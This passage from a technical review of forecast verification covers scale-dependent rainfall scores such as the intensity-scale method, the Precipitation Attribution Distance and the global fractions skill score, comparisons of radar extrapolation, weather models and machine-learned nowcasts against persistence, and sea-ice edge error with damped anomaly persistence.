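The best scale can differ between methods even for the same forecasts. Ebert tested 42 days of Australian daily rain forecasts against rain gauges. For the multi-event table, she used the share of events that were forecast minus the share of non-events with a false alarm. Widening the window adds both hits and false alarms, so this score peaks at a particular width, which was about 100 km for rain above 5 mm. The CSRR was best at about 200 km. A forecaster could therefore look for signs of moderate rain within about 50 km of a location, but would need a wider area to estimate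 the probabilities of different amounts.

### Splitting the error into bands of scale

When an analyst averages two maps, small-scale errors disappear from the comparison. Casati, Ross and Stephenson (2004), in *A new intensity-scale approach for the verification of spatial precipitation forecasts*, keep them by splitting the error into separate bands. They use wavelets, which are localised patterns of different sizes, but the calculation needs only block averages:

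1. Replace each forecast value with the observed value of the same rank, so that both maps contain the same amounts of rain.
2. Choose a threshold and turn both maps into yes/no maps.
3. Subtract the observed map from the forecast. False alarms become 1, misses become −1 and correct cells become 0.
4. Average this error map over blocks of 2 × 2 cells. The difference between the original and averaged error maps is the finest band.
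5. Average over blocks of 4 × 4 cells. The difference between the 2 × 2 and 4 × 4 averages is the next band.
6. Continue until one block covers the whole map, then calculate the mean squared value of each band.

The bands do not overlap, so their mean squared errors add up to the total. If $b$ is the base rate and $L$ the number of bands, the skill score for band $l$ is

$$\text{SS}_l = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}_l}{2b(1-b)/L}$$

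Here $2b(1-b)$ is the expected error of a random forecast with the right number of events, and this error is divided equally among the bands. The skill score for the whole map is the average of the band scores.

We can apply this to the earlier 4 × 4 grid, where the model predicted two new city cells and put both in the wrong place:

| Band | Mean squared error | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Differences within 2 × 2 blocks | 0.219 | −1.00 |
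| Differences between 2 × 2 blocks | 0.031 | 0.71 |
| Whole map | 0.250 | −0.14 |

This model had no error on a map averaged to one block. Separate bands show both its success at the larger scale and its failure at the smaller one.

The score also accounts for how common the event is. Casati and colleagues compare a front that covers half of a map with a shower that covers 2% of it. Both forecasts are slightly displaced and have the same error, 0.04. The front's skill score is 0.92 because most of it overlaps the observed front, while the shower's is −0.02 because it misses the observed shower completely.

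They tested the method on six three-hour rain forecasts from 1999, made by the Met Office's NIMROD system, which combines advected rain patterns with a weather model. In all six, skill was negative in the bands below 40 km and mostly positive above. In one case, the forecast misplaced a storm 100–200 km across by nearly its whole length, and skill was also negative in the 160-km band for thresholds between 0.5 and 4 mm per hour. Three hours later, the forecast placed the same storm better, and large-scale skill improved.

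The boundary at 40 km depends partly on dividing the random forecast's error equally among the bands. If the errors were scattered independently over the cells, three quarters of the squared error would be in the finest band. With the eight bands that Casati and colleagues used, such a forecast would score −5 in the 5-km band but 0.91 in the 40-km band, despite having no skill. A positive score in a broad band is therefore weak evidence of skill. The negative score at 160 km is a much clearer sign of a large error.

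Casati and colleagues tried calculating the random error separately for each band, but the results were misleading because real rain falls in clusters. Persistence avoids this problem, since the latest rain map has realistic clusters. An analyst can split the persistence error into the same bands and use it in place of the random error. In the example of two-part fields, the model then has a skill score of 0.50 for the large-scale part and −0.11 for the local noise.

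*New Developments of the Intensity-Scale Technique* describes a later version of the method that drops the matching of rainfall amounts so that it can also score biased forecasts. This version also adds confidence intervals, which the original six cases lacked.

### How far must the rain move?

A more direct measure of position error is how far the forecast rain would have to move to match the observed rain. The smallest possible average distance is called the Wasserstein distance. The time needed to calculate it exactly grows with the cube of the number of points, which is impractical for a global map with millions of them.

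The Precipitation Attribution Distance (PAD), which Gregor Skok introduced in 2023, is a faster approximation. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a random rainy point on one map and find the nearest rainy point on the other.
2. Match as much rain as both points have, record the distance, and subtract the matched amount from both.
3. Do the same starting from the other map, and keep alternating until no more rain can be matched.

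If $a_k$ is the amount matched in step $k$ and $d_k$ the distance, then

$$\text{PAD} = \frac{\sum_k d_k a_k}{\sum_k a_k}$$

The result can be larger than the true minimum because it depends on the order of matching. Suppose equal amounts of rain fell at kilometres 0 and 3 of a road, but the forecast put them at kilometres 2 and 6. Starting from the rain at 0 gives distances of 2 and 3 km, an average of 2.5 km. Starting from the rain at 3 gives distances of 1 and 6 km, an average of 3.5 km. On maps with more than about 1,000 rainy points, the random order changes the result negligibly from run to run.

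In *Spatial Verification of Global Precipitation Forecasts*, Skok and Lledó (2024) adapted the method to the whole globe. Distances there follow the curved surface, but the fastest search for nearest neighbours, which divides space into ever smaller regions using a k-d tree, requires straight-line distances. They therefore treated the points as positions in three-dimensional space and measured straight through the Earth. This finds the same nearest point, because a longer straight line always corresponds to a longer path over the surface. They also matched volumes of water instead of depths, because their grid cells range from 18 to 93 square kilometres. Comparing two maps of 6.6 million points takes one or two minutes on a single processor core.

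On a global map, leftover rain can be matched with rain in an unrelated weather system. Skok and Lledó therefore left rain unmatched if there was none within 3,000 km on the other map. In one nine-day forecast, this lowered the PAD from 786 to 585 km. The limit is partly subjective, but limits of 2,000 and 4,000 km gave the same ranking of lead times and regions.

They applied the method to seven years of ECMWF forecasts, from 2016 to 2023. The average distances were:

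| Region | One day ahead | Nine days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Tropics | About 230 km | About 495 km |
| Mid-latitudes | About 130 km | About 675 km |

Tropical thunderstorms are hard to locate in a forecast even a day ahead, but the main tropical rain belt moves little in nine days. Mid-latitude storms are easier to locate at first but can later be far from their forecast positions.

Cell-by-cell error grew much less with lead time than the PAD did, because a forecast storm that completely misses its observed position already receives the full double penalty. For rain on one day in September 2019, the PAD rose from 376 km for the five-day forecast to 638 km for the nine-day forecast, while the amount of overlapping rain fell by less than a third.

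The PAD has to be read together with the amount of unmatched rain, because multiplying all the forecast rain by a constant could lower the PAD but leave more rain unmatched. The unmatched share rose from about 2% one day ahead to about 6% nine days ahead. Smoothing tended to increase the PAD of short-range forecasts, so it would usually not improve their scores, but its effect at longer lead times was mixed.

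These distances are probably too favourable to the model, because Skok and Lledó used its own first-day forecasts in place of observations. They also do not measure skill relative to persistence. The tropical rain belt moves slowly, so persistence could also have a low PAD there.

### Neighbourhoods on a sphere

The FSS is difficult to calculate globally for a different reason. On a flat, regular grid, a computer can quickly find the fraction of rainy cells in every window by reusing running sums. This shortcut fails on a global grid because the cells vary in size and spacing. Skok and Kosovelj (2025), in *Smoothing and spatial verification of global fields*, report that checking every pair of points on the ECMWF grid takes about 11 hours for one map and a window with a 1,000 km radius.

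They developed two faster methods. One uses a k-d tree that stores the total for each region. If a region lies completely inside the window, the computer adds its total in one step, so it only has to check individual points near the window's edge. This reduces the time to eight minutes.

The other method starts with the total for one window, moves to a neighbouring point, subtracts the cells that have left the window and adds those that have entered. It takes about three seconds, but the computer first has to create lists of these changes. Creating them for 16 window sizes took 23 hours on ten processor threads, and the list for a 1,000-km radius takes up 12 GB. A centre that checks its forecasts every day would have to create the lists only once.

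Skok and Kosovelj then weight each cell by its area in all the sums of the FSS formula. They use circular windows, which, unlike square ones, are not sensitive to the direction of an error.

Skok and Kosovelj demonstrated the score on forecasts for six hours of one day in March 2022, again using the model's own output as the observations. For rain above 0.1 mm, the FSS was mostly above 0.7 even nine days ahead. It could be as low as 0.1 for rain above 10 mm. They attribute the high values for light rain to the tropics, which dominate the global score and have a rain belt that stays in roughly the same place. Over the islands and seas around Indonesia, the nine-day forecast of light rain was almost as good as the one-day forecast.

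When a forecast scores nearly the same nine days ahead as one day ahead, much of its score probably comes from the region's usual weather. A local climatology would then also score well, and persistence might too.

Skok and Kosovelj also propose a version that uses rainfall amounts instead of a threshold and raises the differences to a power $p$. The power affects how much each region counts. With $p = 2$, the tropics account for about 62% of the rainfall sum in the denominator and the polar regions less than 2%. With $p = 0.5$, the shares are about 50% and 10%.

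### Where the methods disagree

By the late 2000s there were so many new methods that their developers organised a project to compare them. In *Intercomparison of spatial forecast verification methods*, Gilleland, Ahijevych and colleagues divide most of them into filtering methods, such as neighbourhood and wavelet methods, and displacement methods. Some displacement methods match individual rain areas and compare their position and size. Others, called field deformation methods, stretch and shift the forecast map until it resembles the observed one.

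Participants first applied their methods to simple ellipses of rain with known errors, as Ahijevych, Gilleland and colleagues describe in *The Spatial Verification Method Intercomparison Project*. One forecast ellipse just touched the observed one and another was much further away, but traditional cell-by-cell scores were the same for both. By the FSS, the nearer ellipse had useful skill in windows above 200 km, while the distant one had none at any reasonable width. The wavelet method put most of the nearer ellipse's error in the 128-km band and shifted the distant one's error towards the 512- and 1,024-km bands.

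Another forecast covered eight times the observed rain area. It had the best traditional scores for hits and false alarms of the five forecasts because it overlapped the observed ellipse. Methods that match rain areas identified the excess directly. Only field deformation methods clearly identified an ellipse with the wrong proportions. Most methods treated it as rotated or displaced.

Field deformation results can also depend on how far the analyst allows the rain to move, much as the PAD depends on its cut-off. When the distant ellipse lay outside one method's search range, the method treated it as a false alarm and tried to shrink it.

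The methods' results differed more for real rain. A panel of 24 people rated three models' forecasts for nine days in 2005. One model's forecasts for 1 June and 4 June both had negative skill on a traditional score for rain above 6 mm in an hour, but the panel rated the 1 June forecast clearly higher. It captured the shape of a long rain band, while the 4 June forecast had a prominent band where none occurred.

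The FSS, like the panel, ranked 1 June above 4 June. It reached the usual target at a width of 60 km for light rain on 1 June, but did not reach it at any width or threshold on 4 June. One field deformation method gave the same ranking at a threshold of 1 mm, with error scores of 1.22 for 1 June and 1.26 for 4 June. At 1.52 mm the order reversed, with 1.40 for 1 June and 1.37 for 4 June. A method that matches rain areas ranked 1 June higher for individual storm cells but 4 June higher for the largest clusters.

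The panel's ratings are not definitive either. Its members included meteorologists, statisticians and software engineers, and the organisers did not tell them what counted as a good forecast or who would use it.

The ranking of the three models also depended on the method. The models came from the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), the National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) and the Center for Analysis and Prediction of Storms (CAPS). Some of these comparisons used more than the nine days:

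| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Wavelet bands | No significant difference |
| Grouping rain into clusters | CAPS best, then NCEP, then NCAR |
| Matching small rain areas by position and shape | NCAR and CAPS better than NCEP |
| Matching the largest rain areas by position and shape | All three about equal |

These results do not necessarily contradict one another, since a model can place large rain systems well but produce too many small storms. Ahijevych and colleagues found that, of the three models, the NCEP model most often predicted too much rain, an error that some methods penalise more heavily than others. But with this many methods, scales and thresholds, a developer could probably find a combination that favours almost any of the models.

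## At what scales and lead times do rainfall forecasts beat persistence?

Rainfall is a good test case because weather radar maps it every 5 or 10 minutes. A researcher can shift the latest map along the rain's recent motion and see how soon it stops resembling the real rain. Any more elaborate nowcast (a forecast for the next few hours) has to beat this shifted map.

### How long rain patterns last

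Germann and Zawadzki, in *Predictability of Precipitation as a Function of Scale from Large-Scale Radar Composites*, measure a pattern's lifetime, roughly the time until the correlation between the forecast and observed maps falls to 0.37 (1/e). In their example from 30 July 1998, over an area of North America 2,720 km across, the lifetime was about 4 hours when the latest map was left in place and about 7 hours with advected persistence. Removing detail with a wavelength below 64 km added roughly another hour.

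*Predictability of Precipitation from Continental Radar Images. Part IV* (Germann, Zawadzki and Turner, 2006) extended the work from that single case to 1,424 hours of rain. Advected patterns in that sample lasted 5.1 hours on average, according to *The Diurnal Cycle of Precipitation from Continental Radar Mosaics* (Berenguer, Surcel and colleagues).

An average for whole maps combines large rain areas with small showers. Foresti and Seed (2014), in *The effect of flow and orography on the spatial distribution*, separated them, using about 1,600 hours of rain over eastern Victoria, Australia. Their radar maps had 2-km cells and came every 10 minutes. For each pair of successive maps they followed these steps:

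1. Estimate the motion of the rain from the two maps.
2. Split each map into bands of different wavelength, the distance from one rainy patch to the next.
3. Move every band of the earlier map to where it should be ten minutes later.
4. Correlate it with the same band of the later map.

They then assumed that the correlation shrinks by the same factor in every further step. If it is $\rho_1$ after one step of length $\Delta t$, it is $\rho_1^n$ after $n$ steps, and the lifetime is

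$$L = -\frac{\Delta t}{\ln \rho_1}$$

For instance, a correlation of 0.82 after ten minutes gives a lifetime of about 50 minutes. The table shows their average lifetimes and two columns that follow from the same assumption.

| Wavelength (km) | Lifetime | Time until the correlation falls to 0.5 | Correlation after one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 171 | 19.2 h | 13.3 h | 0.95 |
| 81 | 8.3 h | 5.8 h | 0.89 |
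| 38 | 2.7 h | 1.9 h | 0.69 |
| 18 | 50 min | 35 min | 0.30 |
| 8 | 19 min | 13 min | 0.04 |
| 4 | 8 min | 6 min | Below 0.01 |

The third column gives the time after which persistence has a larger squared error than climatology. At the end of a pattern's lifetime, its correlation is 0.37 and the squared error of persistence is 1.26 times that of climatology. Lifetimes therefore overstate how long the unchanged pattern is a useful forecast.

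Halving the wavelength of a rainfall feature shortens its lifetime by a factor of about 2.5. Foresti and Seed extended this relationship to features of about 1 km and got a lifetime of around one minute, which is shorter than the interval between radar scans. Moving the latest map therefore cannot put kilometre-sized detail in the right place half an hour later, even if the nowcast has 1-km cells.

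The longest and shortest lifetimes in the table are uncertain. Foresti and Seed assume that the rain keeps its initial motion, which is reasonable for a few hours but leads them to overestimate the longest lifetimes. The shortest lifetime is less than the ten minutes between maps.

Lifetimes also depend on the weather and the terrain. Features of about 18 km lasted an average of 34 minutes in strong northwesterly flow and 80 minutes in weak southeasterly flow. Rain lasted up to twice as long on slopes facing the wind as on sheltered ones. In the United States, Berenguer and colleagues found that advected patterns lasted 5.2 hours in forecasts started in the early afternoon, when new storms typically form beside the Rocky Mountains, and 7.2 hours in forecasts started in the evening, when the storms had become organised. A model could therefore show more skill relative to persistence in the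 afternoon without being more accurate.

### Why small features lose predictability first

One reason is that the same position error matters more for a small feature. If a regular wave pattern with wavelength $\lambda$ is out of place by a distance $d$, its correlation with the true pattern is

$$r = \cos\left(\frac{2\pi d}{\lambda}\right)$$

If a forecast misplaces the rain by 5 km, its correlation with the observed rain is 0.98 at a wavelength of 171 km and 0.68 at 38 km. At 18 km the correlation is −0.17, because the forecast puts much of the rain in the gaps between the real showers. An error of 5 km/h in the estimated speed produces a 5 km position error in an hour.

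The growth and decay of rainfall appear to reduce predictability more than changes in storm motion, which Germann and colleagues found had a small but not negligible role. A single shower can form and disappear within an hour, but a rain area hundreds of kilometres across can keep its general shape while showers inside it come and go.

Foresti and Seed report that extrapolating the growth of rain as well as its motion hardly improves forecasts, except where mountains repeatedly cause rain to grow or weaken in the same places. They cite a 2012 study by Radhakrishna and colleagues in which patterns of growth and decay lasted only a tenth as long as the rain patterns. *NWP and radar extrapolation comparisons and explanation of errors* likewise concludes that large-scale trends do not help to correct extrapolation locally. Advected persistence, which extrapolates only motion, is therefore a fairly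 strong null model for the first hour or two.

Physical weather models also lose predictability at small scales first. *A Study on the Scale Dependence of the Predictability of Precipitation Patterns* (Surcel, Zawadzki and Yau, 2015) compared the members of a high-resolution ensemble that used radar data. After 30 hours, rain features smaller than 300 km were completely uncorrelated between members, although each member still produced a detailed map. This comparison measures how quickly the ensemble's forecasts diverged from each other, and their agreement with real rain could be better or worse.

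### When weather models overtake extrapolation

Extrapolation starts from the observed rain, so it is very accurate at first but deteriorates quickly. A weather model calculates how the atmosphere develops, but its initial rain is often in the wrong place. Lin, Vasić and colleagues (2005), in *Precipitation forecast skill of numerical weather prediction models and radar nowcasts*, measured the lead time at which the two are equally good.

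The comparison used the critical success index (CSI), which is the figure of merit for a single kind of event. Over 21 days in 2003 and 2004, extrapolation began with a CSI above 60%, while the weather models stayed near 30% for the whole nine hours. The models' hit rate, the share of observed events they predicted, also stayed at about 50%, while extrapolation's began at more than 80%.

Berenguer and colleagues repeated the comparison for 24 days in spring 2008 with newer models. All four of these crossovers are for hourly rain in the central and eastern United States:

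| Weather models | Threshold | Comparison grid | Extrapolation is ahead for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM and Eta, 10 and 12 km (Lin and colleagues) | 0.1 mm | 12 km | 5–6 h on hit rate, 7–8 h on CSI |
| GEM and WRF, 15 and 28 km (Lin and colleagues) | 0.1 mm | 5 km | About 6 h |
| GEM and WRF, 15 and 4 km, without radar data (Berenguer and colleagues) | 0.2 mm | 32 km | Up to 5 h |
| WRF, 4 km, with radar data (Berenguer and colleagues) | 0.2 mm | 32 km | 3–4 h |

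The lead time at which a model overtakes extrapolation depends on the measure as well as the model. When scored by hit rate, the Eta model overtook extrapolation about 1.5 hours earlier than GEM did. Lin and colleagues attribute this to GEM's sharper rain features, which are easier to misplace.

Radar data help a model start with rain in the right place, but the 2008 models lost much of this benefit within two hours. The crossover times are also less precise than they appear in the table, because extrapolation was significantly better than the radar-assisted model only for the first two hours, and better than the same model without radar data only for the first four. These models date from 2008 or earlier, so current ones may well overtake extrapolation sooner.

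Both studies also used radar maps as the observations. This probably gives extrapolation a small advantage over a model that predicts the true rain, because extrapolation starts with the radar's errors, and some of them will still be in the observations an hour later.

The lead time at which weather models overtook extrapolation hardly changed when Lin and colleagues removed features smaller than 48 or 96 km. Both methods scored higher, because large features last longer and weather models predict them better than small ones. Raising the threshold to 0.5 or 1 mm also made little difference.

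A forecaster does not have to switch from one method to the other at the crossover. Imhoff (2023), in *Scale dependent blending of ensemble rainfall nowcasts and numerical weather*, describes software that blends them separately at each scale, with weights that depend on how well each forecast correlates with the observations. In one version, the weights for two forecasts are

$$\begin{pmatrix} w_1 \\ w_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & c \\ c & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} r_1 \\ r_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

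where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the forecasts' correlations with the observations and $c$ is their correlation with each other. Suppose both forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and 0.25 with each other. Each gets a weight of 0.4, and the blend's squared error is 0.60 times the variance. Either forecast alone, optimally damped, would have an error of 0.75. The blend is therefore clearly better than both at the very moment when they are equally good.

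Without a weather model, the formula weights extrapolation by $r_1$, which is damped persistence at each scale. With the Australian lifetimes, a forecast for an hour ahead would keep 89% of the departures from average at a wavelength of 81 km but only 30% at 18 km.

### Machine-learned forecasts

DGMR, Ravuri and colleagues' 2021 generative radar model, was an early success for machine learning in rainfall forecasting and has become a standard baseline for newer systems. *LangPrecip (2025)*, which combines radar maps with text descriptions, compares against DGMR on Swedish radar data up to 80 minutes ahead. Its other baselines include pySTEPS, open-source software that extrapolates radar maps.

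*ForeSay (2026)* then compares a newer system with LangPrecip and 12 other baselines on 1,000 Swedish cases, each a grid of 256 × 256 cells. For rain above 6.3 mm per hour, the CSI at single cells was:

| Lead time | ForeSay | LangPrecip, the strongest baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.266 | 0.132 |
| 80 minutes | 0.080 | 0.040 |

ForeSay's score is twice as high at both lead times, but a CSI of 0.080 means that heavy rain was both forecast and observed in only 8% of the cells where it was either forecast or observed. For rain above 0.06 mm per hour, the two systems were level by 45 minutes. ForeSay's large advantage in matching individual cells of heavy rain did not extend to the fractions skill score, which compares neighbourhoods of cells. It trailed the best baseline on that score by about 0.02 at 80 minutes. A comparison with LangPrecip cannot give a skill score relative to advected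 persistence, because that requires the score of the moved radar map in the same cases.

Some recent tests use a persistence forecast that leaves the rain in place. *Physics-Based Deep Spatiotemporal Hyperlocal Radar Nowcasting with a Multi-Variable U-Net (2026)* reports root-mean-square errors and correlations for radar reflectivity, the strength of the radar echo on a logarithmic scale (dBZ). One can calculate two skill scores from these figures. The last column uses Mayer and Yang's formula, which assumes that both forecasts have been optimally damped. The formula is only approximate here because the correlations describe spatial patterns.

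| Lead time (min) | Error of persistence (dBZ) | Error of the model (dBZ) | Skill relative to persistence (MSE) | Skill after damping both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 2.32 | 3.41 | −1.17 | −0.45 |
| 31 | 4.31 | 4.28 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 54 | 4.80 | 4.42 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 85 | 5.46 | 4.75 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The model beats persistence after about half an hour. According to the study, the model's early disadvantage is inevitable because storms have not yet had time to change. But a network that receives the latest radar map could match persistence by copying it, so the model's much larger error at 7.5 minutes suggests that it loses information it was given.

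At 85 minutes, the model's skill score is still 0.19 after damping, so smoothing does not explain most of its advantage. Motion might explain most of it, because the baseline leaves every storm where it was. The result therefore does not show whether the model predicts anything beyond recent motion.

*Computationally-efficient deep learning models for nowcasting of precipitation (2025)*, an entry in the Weather4cast 2025 competition, has the same limitation. Its two neural networks had lower squared errors than persistence at every lead time. Persistence is an especially weak baseline for squared error, because both moving the rain and smoothing it would lower the error.

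*Observation-guided Interpolation Using Graph Neural Networks for High-Resolution Nowcasting in Switzerland* (Miralles, Nerini and colleagues, 2025) used a neighbourhood score and a much stronger baseline, the operational Swiss nowcasting system INCA. INCA relies mainly on extrapolated rain at first and gradually blends into a weather model over six hours. It is therefore close to advected persistence in the first hour but harder to beat than advected persistence later.

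The researchers trained two neural networks on a 1.1-km grid. One learned to reproduce INCA's analyses, which are its best estimates of current conditions. The other learned from radar, weather stations and a weather model. The researchers compared both networks with INCA using the fractions skill score in 10-km windows, for rain above 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 3 mm per hour. INCA scored higher at lead times under 40 minutes, and both networks scored higher from 40 minutes onwards.

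The forecasts were checked against INCA's own analyses, which favours INCA at the shortest lead times and the network trained on those analyses at every lead time. The other network's result is therefore better evidence of skill. The test covered 240 forecasts, all from September 2024. Both networks also received a weather-model forecast for six hours ahead, which gave them information about growth and decay that a radar map alone cannot provide.

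Miralles and colleagues calculate skill scores by dividing the improvement over the baseline by the baseline's score. The usual formula divides it by the gap between the baseline and a perfect forecast, so their published scores aren't directly comparable with standard ones. If the fractions skill score rises from 0.80 to 0.84, their formula gives 0.05, while the usual one gives 0.20.

*An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting (2025)* compares Google's Global MetNet with the US weather model HRRR. In windows 0.05 to 0.25 degrees wide (roughly 5 to 28 km north to south), Global MetNet had the higher fractions skill score until a lead time of about 12 hours, when HRRR matched it. In windows 1 degree wide, HRRR scored higher. The study gives little weight to the wide windows because local warnings need more precise positions. That is reasonable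 for warnings, but someone who needs a rainfall forecast for a large river basin might prefer HRRR.

Beating a weather model in the first few hours is weak evidence that a forecast beats persistence, because extrapolation can also beat the model then. Even one hour ahead, rainfall amounts from an earlier version of HRRR were off by more than a factor of two about half the time, according to *NWP and radar extrapolation comparisons and explanation of errors*. Global MetNet's advantage over weather models between 6 and 12 hours is stronger evidence, because weather models outperformed extrapolation by then in the older studies.

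Other comparisons mainly use learned baselines. *Nowcast3D for effective precipitation nowcasting (2025)* reports that its model had the highest neighbourhood CSI of all methods tested for extreme rain in Maoming, China, on 16 June 2025, on a 0.01-degree grid (about 1 km). Nowcast3D also outperformed NowcastNet, another neural network, on a score for probability forecasts. The Maoming result comes from one storm, so it shows that the system can handle an extreme case but not how often it would beat advected persistence.

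### Why training on squared error smooths the map

Training adjusts a neural network's settings to reduce a measure of error, called the loss. The usual choice is the mean squared error, which penalises a misplaced storm twice, once where it was forecast and once where it occurred. When a storm's location is uncertain, a forecast of weak rain over all the likely places gives the lowest expected error.

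As with damped persistence, the squared error is lowest when the forecast varies only $r$ times as much as the real rain, where $r$ is the correlation between them. That correlation is lower for small features and falls with lead time, so a network trained to minimize squared error learns to produce smoother maps at longer lead times, with fine detail disappearing first.

Damping can improve the score substantially without adding any information. Suppose the variance of the rain is divided equally among wavelengths of 81, 38 and 18 km, with the one-hour correlations from the Australian data. The average squared error of advected persistence is then 0.75 times the variance. Multiplying each band by its own correlation lowers this to 0.55, so the damped map has a skill score of 0.27 relative to the undamped map.

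Meteorologists have long smoothed forecasts deliberately. Turner, Zawadzki and Germann (2004), in *Predictability of Precipitation from Continental Radar Images. Part III*, designed filters that remove unpredictable detail from radar extrapolation. When Lin and colleagues applied this kind of filter, extrapolation had a lower absolute error than the weather models for up to 12 hours, but the models still did better on the other scores after about six hours. The filtered map is the fairest null model for a network trained on squared error, because both benefit from smoothing.

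### Training models to keep detail

In 2025, Subich and colleagues proposed a loss that removes the reward for smoothing, the adjusted mean squared error. Chappell, Arana and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Aware and Spatially-Localised Optimisation of Kilometre-Scale MLWP Models*, use the same idea in a new form. It treats each band of wavelengths separately. Let $P$ be the variance of the real rain in the band, $q$ the amplitude of the forecast detail divided by that of the real detail, and $r$ the correlation between them. The squared error is then the sum of an amplitude error and a pattern error:

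$$P\left[(q-1)^2 + 2q(1-r)\right]$$

The second term shrinks as the forecast gets flatter, which is what makes smoothing worthwhile. The adjusted loss replaces the factor $q$ in this term with the larger of $q^2$ and 1:

$$P\left[(q-1)^2 + 2\max(q^2, 1)(1-r)\right]$$

Flattening the forecast no longer reduces the penalty for a wrong pattern. For a correlation of 0.5 and $P = 1$, the two losses are:

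| Forecast amplitude $q$ | Squared error | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat map) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1 (realistic) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.50 |

The squared error is lowest at half the real amplitude, while the adjusted loss is lowest at the full amplitude. This is true for any correlation below 1. A network trained with the adjusted loss should therefore produce realistic detail even where it cannot predict that detail's position, which will raise its ordinary squared error.

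Subich and colleagues separated the scales with waves that cover the whole globe, and a regional model can use similar waves across its own area. These waves aren't tied to a location, so correcting missing detail over Scotland can also affect the forecast over southern England. Chappell and colleagues replaced them with wavelets, each of which covers only a small part of the map. Their loss adds the amplitude and pattern errors for six scales and six directions to the ordinary squared error of the broadest pattern.

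The test of the wavelet loss used an experimental model that covers the United Kingdom with 1.5-km cells. Three versions of the model had the same design but different losses: squared error, the adjusted loss with whole-map waves, and the wavelet loss. Each version produced forecasts up to ten days ahead, four times a day, for all of 2023.

The version trained on squared error generally had slightly lower errors at individual weather stations, particularly for rain. The wavelet version usually did better on a neighbourhood score, which treats the forecast values in a window 4.5, 10.5 or 16.5 km wide around each station as a range of possible outcomes. The improvement was clearest for wind, smaller for rain, and less consistent at longer lead times. Better local amounts could also raise this score, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that the forecast detail was close to the right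 place.

For six-hour rain totals a day ahead, the wavelet version had a higher fractions skill score than the squared-error version at almost all thresholds and window sizes. The gains were largest for heavier rain in wider windows. Some of the gain may come from predicting heavy rain more often. Scoring the forecasts with percentile thresholds would show how much comes from placing the rain more accurately.

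The wavelet version also outperformed the one trained with whole-map waves on most measures, though by smaller margins for the fractions skill score. Its maps varied more realistically at small scales, but all three versions still predicted too little of the heaviest rain.

Chappell and colleagues compare the three versions only with one another, so their results show the effect of the loss, not skill relative to persistence. Beating the latest rain map a day ahead would prove little anyway, because the map's average lifetime is only about five hours, even with advection. Local climatology would be a harder test at that lead time.

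## Do forecasts of sea ice, armed conflict and earthquakes beat their null models?

Rain patterns last for hours, but the edge of the sea ice can stay nearly still for days, and a civil war can go on in the same district for years. Large earthquakes are so rare that last year's map is almost empty. A null model that is hard to beat for one of these subjects can be useless for another:

| Subject | Common grid | Demanding null model | Typical score |
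|---|---|---|---|
| Sea ice | Cells 5 to 25 km wide | Today's departure from normal, fading with time | Area where the ice maps disagree |
| Armed conflict | Half-degree cells, or whole countries | No deaths, or a continuation of recent deaths | Error in the number of deaths |
| Earthquakes | Cells 0.01 to 0.1 degrees wide | A smoothed map of past earthquakes | Information gain per earthquake |

The scores measure different things, so they can't show which subject is easiest to forecast.

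### The area where two ice maps disagree

Researchers use satellite data to estimate sea-ice concentration, the share of each cell's surface that is ice. They usually count a cell as ice-covered if its concentration is at least 15%, which divides the map into ice and open water with an edge between them.

Goessling, Tietsche and colleagues (2016), in *Predictability of the Arctic sea ice edge*, introduced the integrated ice-edge error (IIEE), the area where the forecast and observed ice cover disagree. If $O$ is the area where only the forecast has ice and $U$ the area where only the observation does, then

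$$\text{IIEE} = O + U = |O - U| + 2\min(O, U)$$

The IIEE has two parts, the error in total ice extent and the misplacement error, which correspond to quantity error and allocation error in land-change modelling. If a forecast has 0.5 million km² too much ice north of Siberia and 0.4 million km² too little near Greenland, the IIEE is 0.9 million km², but the error in total extent is only 0.1 million km².

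Comparing total extent treats the whole Arctic as one block, which is the coarsest comparison. In six climate models, Goessling and colleagues found that errors in extent made up only 22% to 53% of the usual difference between the ice edges of different years. If the edge had $n$ equally variable segments that moved independently, the expected share of extent error would be $1/\sqrt{n}$, or one third for nine segments.

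Extent is also easier to predict than the position of the ice edge. Each climate model forecast its own simulated ice from 1 July, starting with almost perfect information. By September, the error in extent was on average about 30% of the usual difference between years, while the IIEE was about 50%. Real forecasts start with worse information, but a forecaster who reports only total extent can expect the same kind of advantage, even though a ship's captain needs to know where the edge is.

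### Letting today's anomaly fade

Damped anomaly persistence starts from the normal state for the target date and adds part of today's departure from normal (the anomaly). The older the anomaly, the less of it remains. For September ice extent, Bushuk, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting September Arctic Sea Ice*, use

$$\text{forecast} = c + r\,\frac{s_{\text{Sep}}}{s_{\text{now}}}\,x$$

where $c$ is the September value expected from the long-term trend, $x$ is today's anomaly, $r$ is the correlation between anomalies on the two dates, and the two $s$ are their standard deviations. This is the damped persistence described earlier, adjusted for a trend and for the fact that ice varies more in some months than in others. Suppose the trend gives 4.5 million km² for September and the ice is now 0.3 million below its trend. If $r$ is 0.4 and September extent varies twice as much, the forecast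 is 4.5 − 0.4 × 2 × 0.3 = 4.26 million km².

Damping each cell separately doesn't work well for the ice edge, because the edge migrates with the seasons. An anomaly in one cell today may matter next month in a different cell. Niraula and Goessling (2021) solved this with a method that moves the anomaly along with the edge:

1. For every cell and date, calculate the share of the previous ten years that had ice.
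2. Find which value of this share today's edge follows. If a stretch of the edge lies where 70% of past years had ice, there is less ice than usual there.
3. Pass this value on to the surrounding cells.
4. For the target date, draw that stretch of the edge where 70% of past years had ice on that date.
5. Mix the resulting map with the climatological frequencies, giving less weight to the anomaly as lead time grows.

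The null model can predict that the ice will advance or retreat, although it contains no physics and uses only past and present ice maps. The weights were tuned on forecasts from 1989 to 1998. For most starting months, the anomaly's weight had fallen to a half by day 30.

In tests on a 25-km grid from 1999 to 2020, the unchanged map was slightly better than the damped forecast for the first two or three days. After that, the damped forecast was the best of the simple methods, and it still beat climatology two months ahead, though only by 0.03 million km² in the Arctic.

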